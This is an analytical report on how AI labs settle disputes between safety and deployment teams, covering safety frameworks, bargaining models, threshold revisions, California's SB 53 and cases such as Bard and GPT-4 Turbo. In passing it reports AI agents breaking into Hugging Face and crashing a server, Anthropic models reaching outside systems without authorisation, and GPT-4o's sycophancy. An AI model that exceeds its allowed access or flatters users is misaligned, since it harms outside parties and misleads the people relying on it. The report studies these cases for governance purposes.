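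OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the staffing criticism directly. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came closest in the same trial, when a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". One could argue from this that the company already employs many safety specialists and a second set of testers would repeat their work. But without its own testers, the committee would depend on the company for nearly everything it knows about the company. Under the restructuring terms, OpenAI has to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing how many people work for the committee.

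### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, which Anthropic introduced in February with version 3.0. In these reports, which it publishes every three to six months, the company assesses the overall risk from its models and gives its reasons for continuing to develop and release them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 the company gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and then its chief science officer, so the person enforcing the safety rules also had a large stake in the research. Under the policy's second version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and settled questions about its deployment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator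 Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the third version as creating "veto points" for large advances in capability, with one each for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's directors, but its direct power over releases is narrower. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This requirement applies if Anthropic argues that a dangerous model is acceptable because its competitors sell something similar, but not if it argues that the model is safe in absolute terms.

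Approving a report is also different from approving a launch, because reports come out on their own schedule and one report can cover several models. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the board to approve any model above a certain capability level before deployment. They consider this a fairly easy way to make the company more accountable.

The Trust has since gained better access to information. Version 3.2, which Anthropic (2026) adopted in April, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. It also requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. None of this lets the Trust stop a release, but a trustee who has read an independent review is much better placed to object to the release.

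Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so he thinks everything depends on trust. Version 3.0 also removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, though version 3.1 makes clear that it remains free to pause. Anthropic's leaders can therefore stop a model if they want to, but it is much less clear that anyone could force them to.

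### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the decision to review councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an early-warning level triggers a response plan, which "appropriate" bodies must review and approve. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model then reaches a capability threshold, a council must also accept the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

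On paper, Google DeepMind's councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group because they give approval, while OpenAI's group only makes recommendations. But the framework doesn't specify which council handles which case, or what happens if two disagree. Senior executives also lead the councils. In 2025, for example, Shane Legg, the co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The councils may therefore bring more people into the decision without making it more independent of management.

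Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, joined by specialist reviewers when needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a risk management framework in August 2025 that relies on "risk owners", each responsible for one type of danger. It contains much less about who approves a release.

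The table summarises the arrangements. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rows follow the companies' 2025 frameworks.

| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | To whom safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | Vice president of research and safety |
| Anthropic | Authors of Risk Reports, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case rests on marginal risk | Responsible Scaling Officer, on compliance |
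| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility staff | Review councils | Review councils | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams, specialist reviewers | Leadership team | Leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these companies gives a veto to the staff who test the models, so testers who want to stop a launch have to convince someone more senior.

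Governments can also stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a system under which labs give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer, and that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. She accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle. But she objects that officials published neither criteria nor deadlines, so labs probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. Teams inside a lab can't easily plan for such a stop because nobody can tell them in advance what would trigger it.

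In California, a developer that breaks its own published safety framework also faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Not For Private Gain. That is a small sum for a company raising billions of dollars, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to check before a launch that staff have followed the framework.

### Formal and real authority

The table above shows who has the right to decide, but someone else may actually make the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information.

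In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects. Without investigating, neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out which project is which with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. If the boss knows, they pick their own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate recommends a project, and the boss accepts it if their interests are similar enough that accepting is better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

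Suppose a chief executive has a 20% chance of understanding the evidence on a model independently, and the advisers have a 75% chance. The chief executive then decides 20% of cases on their own judgement. The advisers decide 60% (0.8 × 0.75), although they have no formal power. In the other 20%, nobody knows enough and nothing happens.

An advisory group that can't "filibuster" may therefore decide most releases, because a busy chief executive has no good reason to second-guess it. This holds only if the group and the executive have similar interests. An executive who thinks that safety staff would delay everything will discount their advice, even when they know more than the executive does. Deployment staff can gain real authority in the same way, because they know things such as what customers need and what competitors are about to launch.

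The same reasoning applies one level up, between the company and the Safety and Security Committee. A part-time committee without staff has a low *E*, so it will mostly accept what the company recommends, however strong its legal powers. Anthropic's Trust has narrower powers over releases but can call in outside reviewers, which raises its *E*. It isn't obvious which body has more influence in practice. Kolter testified that the committee asked for information far more often than it formally requested a delay. This fits the theory, since a body with authority but little information would be expected to ask for more.

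Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to close supervision. If the boss's chance of finding out rises from 20% to 50%, the chance that the subordinate's knowledge will matter falls from 80% to 50%, so the subordinate has less reason to investigate. In this case, that seems a fairly weak argument against giving the committee a large staff of its own. The company's testers might then put in less effort, but a tester whose warnings the chief executive tends to ignore may work harder if a well-informed committee is also listening.

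In the model, nothing happens when nobody is informed, but a lab with a launch date may go ahead anyway. If the committee is uninformed, a release will be held back if it needs prior approval, but will go ahead if the committee can only object. The restructuring terms describe an approval right, which suggests the safer default, but without the contract it is hard to be sure that every release needs approval.

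Formal authority also has little effect if a decision never reaches the people who hold it. OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, and people there later disputed whether certain launches had needed its approval. The Hugging Face hack shows a different gap, because no release was pending. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that the company did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The people who made these decisions had the information but misjudged how serious it was. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings.

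### What a veto does to the bargain

In the previous section's worked example, either team could appeal to a chief executive who tended to protect launch dates. Without an agreement, deployment would get 45 points and safety 15. Nash's rule picked an on-time launch to selected customers with 2% of compute for evaluations, which gave deployment 60 points and safety 45.

Now suppose the lab gives the safety team a veto. If the teams can't agree, the lab delays the release. The deployment team expects only 10 points from a delay. The safety team expects 40, because a delay prevents a release the team fears. Its score isn't higher because using the veto makes enemies and the team may lose it. The points for each package stay the same.

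| Launch | Access | Compute | Deployment | Safety | Product of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| On time | Everyone | 2% | 75 | 0 | Safety refuses |
| On time | Everyone | 6% | 65 | 25 | Safety refuses |
| On time | Selected | 2% | 60 | 45 | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| On time | Selected | 6% | 50 | 70 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Late | Everyone | 2% | 25 | 20 | Safety refuses |
| Late | Everyone | 6% | 15 | 45 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
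| Late | Selected | 2% | 10 | 65 | 0 × 25 = 0 |
| Late | Selected | 6% | 0 | 90 | Deployment refuses |

Nash's rule now selects the package with 6% of compute for evaluations. Deployment falls from 60 points to 50, and safety rises from 45 to 70. The safety team never uses its veto, so an outsider counting blocked releases would conclude that the veto had no effect. For the same reason, Kolter's two formal requests are a poor measure of his committee's influence. Teams may have planned other launches so that the committee wouldn't object.

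At the real labs, the safety team would have to persuade a committee or a board to step in. Suppose an appeal leads to a stop with probability *p*, and otherwise the chief executive decides as before. If both teams go by average points, safety's fallback is 15 + 25*p* and deployment's is 45 − 35*p*. Nash's rule switches to the 6% package once *p* is above about 16%. With these invented numbers, a committee that stopped roughly one disputed release in six would improve the safety team's deal as much as giving the team its own veto. But the committee would need a reputation for stepping in, which it can't acquire if it never hears about disputes.

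Economists who follow Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky would expect a veto to have less effect here, because they would have predicted the 50/70 package from the start.

A veto that carries no penalty can also block reasonable deals. If the safety team faced no ill will for using its veto and expected 75 points from holding the model back, only the last package in the table would satisfy it, and the deployment team would reject that package. The lab would then delay the release even though both teams could have tolerated a limited launch.

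The veto also doesn't change the launch date, because the safety team uses it to bargain for more compute. The public is still exposed to the 40 points of harm. This is a reason to give the veto to people who can't trade their approval for more compute for their own department, such as directors who are allowed to consider only the mission. They would still need someone to tell them about the 40 points of harm.

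## How are disputes over evaluation criteria settled?

A safety team and a deployment team can avoid some arguments by agreeing, before anyone tests a model, which results would delay its release. A safety framework is largely a set of such agreements. They work well only when a test clearly shows whether the model has reached a threshold and the people bound by that threshold can't change it.

### Betting on a test

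Negotiation theorists call this a contingent agreement, because its terms depend on a fact nobody knows yet. Lax and Sebenius recommended it for negotiators who disagree about the future, since neither has to persuade the other. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie made a similar case to business readers in *Betting on the Future* (1999). In AI policy, the usual term is "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks and later joined Anthropic, explained the term in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must either have certain protections in place or delay the model.

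Suppose a test will look for a serious danger in a new model. The deployment team puts the chance of a serious finding at 5%, and the safety team puts it at 30%. Such a finding would trigger a delay, which deployment counts as a loss of 100 points and safety counts as a gain of 100. Deployment therefore expects to lose 5 points (0.05 × 100), and safety expects to gain 30 (0.30 × 100).

Deployment won't give up 5 points for nothing, but safety can offer something in return. Suppose safety drops its objection to a product feature, losing 15 points while deployment gains 15. Deployment then expects to be 10 points ahead and safety 15 points ahead, so both accept the deal. Any concession that transfers between 5 and 30 points from safety to deployment would work. If both teams had put the chance at 20%, no such transfer would have left them both better off, so in this example the deal depends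 on their disagreement.

That gain is slightly suspect, because the teams can't both be right about the odds. If the true chance is 5%, safety has given up 15 points for something worth 5. A stronger reason to sign is that the delay comes when it is most useful. Suppose a delay is worth 100 points to safety if the model is dangerous and only 10 if it isn't, and both teams put the chance of danger at 20%. If they always delayed, deployment would lose 100 points and safety would gain 28 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10). With a reliable test, delaying only after a finding means that deployment loses 20 on average and safety gains 20, so safety keeps most of the benefit while deployment loses a fifth as much.

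Bazerman and Gillespie also pointed out that offering a bet can expose a bluff. If a deployment manager insists that a finding is very unlikely but turns down the 15 points, the manager probably thinks the chance is above 15%.

After signing, each team has 100 points at stake, so the deployment team would like an easy test and the safety team would like a harsh one. Bazerman and Gillespie therefore advised people to bet on outcomes that both sides can observe and neither can secretly influence, and to check that someone can enforce the terms. AI labs have trouble meeting these conditions.

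### When the test gives no clear answer

OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity covers a model that can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, Zach Stein-Perlman called the lower threshold, High, "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold extremely high. He also found it unclear how much assurance OpenAI would want from its safeguards against misuse.

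Test scores alone don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. This is reasonable, because a model can do well on a test if it saw the answers in training. But it leaves the teams without an agreed result that would delay a release, so they still have to argue later about whether the model has reached the threshold.

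OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that staff built another test because Astra might already have seen some of the flaws in ExploitBench. The new test used 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A team that wanted to avoid the label could have objected that these few targets weren't "many" systems, but in this case the vague wording didn't prevent a finding against the launch side's interests.

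Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

A lab needs a rule for inconclusive results, and this rule can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a test shows danger 5% of the time, shows safety 55% of the time and is inconclusive the other 40%. Deployment is delayed 5% of the time if the safety team has to prove danger, but 45% of the time if the deployment team has to prove safety.

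OpenAI and Anthropic have both sometimes put the burden of proof on the side that wants to proceed. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological and chemical risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). OpenAI says it similarly treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out, as it did with Astra.

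Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. According to the model's system card, none thought Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, though it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

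Asking staff makes sense because they know things about the work that no benchmark captures. But 16 people is a small sample, they all worked for the company that the answer would affect, and their productivity estimates varied so widely that they probably weren't all measuring the same thing.

Anthropic partly got around this weakness by doing much of the work that the threshold would have required. For a model over the threshold, the company had to identify in writing the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. If a safeguard takes little work, two teams can disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold and still agree on what to do. This would be much harder if crossing it required a six-month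 pause.

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report together with reviews by its Alignment Stress Testing team and by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Under Anthropic's current policy, at least 200 employees receive the full text of each Risk Report, so a tester among them who disagrees can read the reasoning and object to it. When the policy's meaning is unclear, including what a threshold means, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

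### Unease without a number

Sometimes people worry about something that no test measures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update got through. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand before a launch thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't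 include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

The numbers were also less reassuring than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. An A/B test of whether people like the model can easily miss the same flaw, or even score it as an improvement. The testers may have had the better evidence, but they couldn't quantify it.

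OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testing by hand, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or poor personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

The new tests deal with sycophancy. The commitment on qualitative evidence is probably the more important change, because it covers problems that nobody has a test for yet. Teams can't set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, but they can agree in advance that a tester's unease is enough to hold a launch while someone investigates. OpenAI didn't go quite that far. It didn't specify how many uneasy testers would be enough to hold a launch, so somebody still has to weigh their concerns against the numbers each time.

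### Changing the rule as the threshold gets closer

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. In the earlier example, the deployment side lost 100 points if there was a finding. Suppose executives who share its priorities can cancel the agreement, but would lose 40 points in trust by doing so. While they put the chance of a finding at 5%, keeping the agreement carries an expected loss of 5 points, so they have no reason to cancel. If early results raise the chance to 60%, the expected loss rises to 60 points, and they lose less by cancelling. An agreement of this kind can therefore last for years and then be cancelled just before it would have affected a decision.

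A company can have a good reason to revise a threshold late. People learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, and they may find that the original rule was a bad one. So it helps to look at whether the new rule is easier to satisfy, and whether the company's reasons would still make sense if no launch were pending.

Several of Anthropic's revisions look like cases of this. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly change it. The argument is decent, and Karnofsky thinks that stopping such employees was unrealistic in the time available. But the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into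 force.

The threshold for automated research changed more. Anthropic announced its decision on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks later. Williams and Freund describe the new threshold as requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. In July it added that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools were merely preventing a slowdown, however much they contributed. Anthropic considers the April changes mostly clarifications, but the April and July changes both settled an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to meet.

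### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so its own doubts were a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. The US government had become less interested in regulation. Some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security for models was "currently not possible".

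Under the old rules, staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought that would badly damage the company for little public benefit, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

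This is what we would expect from the betting example. If a finding would lose someone 10,000 points instead of 100, everyone who works on the test has a reason to hope for a particular answer, and some will have a reason to influence it. Lowering the stakes should make reports more honest. It also makes them less useful as protection, because a report of high risk no longer automatically leads to a delay. Karnofsky's compromise is to set ambitious but achievable goals and rely on embarrassment and annoyed managers to get people to meet them. He acknowledges that this may be a weaker incentive.

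According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

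Anthropic can reply that the old promise was never absolute, since earlier versions allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones. Karnofsky accepts, however, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself unconditionally. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, because they thought the company probably wouldn't have paused anyway and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their argument is persuasive about a long pause but less so about short delays, which a lab can accept more easily and which a firm rule might still have secured.

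Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI came close enough to doing so that the prediction is worth checking.

### The Astra pause

If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it hadn't yet worked out the framework's Critical standards when it concluded, on 6 August 2026, that Astra might have crossed the threshold. The company therefore had to decide what counted as safe enough after it had already built the model, a situation that agreeing on criteria in advance should prevent.

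OpenAI slowed work on Astra but did not stop it entirely, because the pause covered only activities that fell short of the new security requirements. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had put on hold. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards good enough for release, and it launched the model two days later.

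The connection between the threshold and the two-week training pause is less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the two weeks as a pause after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The threshold may have prolonged or widened a slowdown that had already begun for another reason.

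Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how the rule is read. If "halt further development" means stopping all work on the model, OpenAI did not follow it. But the halt applied only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and the company listed stricter controls on the day it announced the problem. On that reading it complied, although it could then have ended almost any halt by publishing a document. A separate rule required the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

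Even so, the framework probably made a difference. OpenAI publicly delayed parts of its most important model because it couldn't rule out a danger, before it had shown that the danger was real. It's hard to know how much the rule contributed, since executives who had just watched their agents break into another company might have slowed down without it. Whether a partial slowdown of a few weeks counts as "significant" under Karnofsky's prediction is subjective.

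Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Without a shared threshold, an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic's safeguards were better or OpenAI was applying a stricter standard.

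OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of its scenarios were still theoretical. Constantin adds that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to the company's chief scientist, it had underestimated the model's abilities. The framework had concentrated on releases, which left a gap around training and testing. OpenAI's plans at that point mostly added duties, although the timing fits the pattern of rules changing when they become burdensome. For example, it now required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its strongest models with tools, whether or not it intended to release them.

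### Thresholds that depend on competitors

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it to mean that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, thought a race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI had included the last condition, that it stay more protective than the rival, specifically to avoid such a race, and the public announcement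 would make it embarrassing to use the clause casually. But the condition is a weak guarantee if the rival has almost no protections.

OpenAI explained Astra's release by arguing that its safeguards were good enough on their own, without citing the clause. The clause could still affect internal discussions, because it gives a deployment team a reason to collect evidence that other labs are careless.

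Anthropic's new policy starts from a lower level of promised safeguards and adds to them in certain situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing an extremely capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match them, again delaying if necessary.

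These conditions are hard to check because labs know little about each other's unreleased models, so each lab's default matters. If OpenAI can't tell what a rival is doing, its stricter safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic in the same position has no duty to delay under these conditions, though it may still choose to.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Developers must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give reasons for it. In the earlier example, the law makes the total penalty for ignoring the agreement larger than the 40 points of lost trust, and makes it harder to change the terms quietly.

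The law applies to the framework a company publishes for this purpose, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The two documents differ in ways that matter for disputes between teams.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
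|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety rules | Compliance with Californian and European rules |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Handled outside the framework | Included, but without settled risk levels |
| Highest level of cyber ability | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No special halt; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
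| Careless competitors | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions | No such clause |
| Changes | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons |

The legal document is stricter in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and has no exception for competitors. It also brings back persuasion, a risk that OpenAI removed from its own framework in 2025. At the time, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against companies dropping risks just as their models approached them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, so OpenAI now has to address it in some form, though the company thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

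But the rule that mattered most for Astra, the halt at the Critical level, appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework describes its top level of cyber ability in almost the same words but attaches no halt to it. If OpenAI had ignored the halt, California might have had trouble penalising it for that alone. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI wrote that together they describe its practices. The prosecutor could perhaps also argue that the company had misled the public about its safety measures, but neither argument is certain to work.

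An earlier dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework called for safeguards against such a model misbehaving when OpenAI used it widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It maintained that it had complied with the law.

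SB 53 makes companies keep their promises, which also gives them a reason to promise less. The law limits this by listing subjects every framework must cover, including how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, but it lets each company choose the thresholds. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its Frontier Governance Framework. A safety team that wants a stricter threshold in this enforceable document may therefore have to persuade the company's lawyers as well as the deployment team, and the lawyers have good reason to prefer a rule the company is sure it can follow.

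## What happened when safety findings met launch dates?

Written rules matter most when a launch is close. Eight disputes from 2022 to 2026 are documented well enough to compare. The company went ahead in five and delayed or dropped the product in three.

### Google's Bard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to launch its own chatbot, Bard. One employee who tried Bard before the launch called it a "pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death, according to Davey Alba and Julia Love's Bloomberg article *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

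Two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team recommended blocking the release of Bard. Their director, Jen Gennai, then edited their risk evaluation. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the *New York Times* cite two people who said she removed the recommendation and played down the risks (*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, 2023). Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, with a waiting list and the label "experiment".

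Gennai agreed that she had changed the document but disputed the rest. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to recommend for or against launching Bard because it was an experiment. Google said it had limited the release because of the internal debate.

If Gennai is right about the rules, the reviewers lost their advisory authority because of the word someone chose to describe the launch. That would make it easy to get around reviewers' objections. An executive who read only the edited version also wouldn't have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

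### Skipping the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Two disputes concern launches that the board didn't review in time, or perhaps at all.

The earlier case began in late 2022, when Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that the tests hadn't involved any OpenAI model. After Roose published *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Microsoft corrected itself, saying that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

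Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's directors learned of the test from an employee, just after a long meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. According to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that winter that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one.

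The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said Turbo didn't need review by the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who hadn't said so.

Murati gave much the same account under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that she testified Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth.

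Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to think badly of Altman. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the directors removed him in 2023. That makes her more believable on the narrower point, though she can't establish Altman's state of mind. He might have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer.

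Natasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had voted to dismiss Altman, so she was partly defending her own decision. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board. Khaleej Times notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

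Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board couldn't accept that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends entirely on Molo's version of the facts, and Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour.

OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied by attacking Schizer's expertise on the grounds that he knew nothing about AI technology. Jackson's main point, The Mendocino Voice reports, was that the nonprofit could pursue its mission with a stake in the company worth about $200 billion. This doesn't address whether Turbo went through review, though it may be a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

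The court never decided the matter. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). OpenAI's win is therefore not evidence either way about the safety board.

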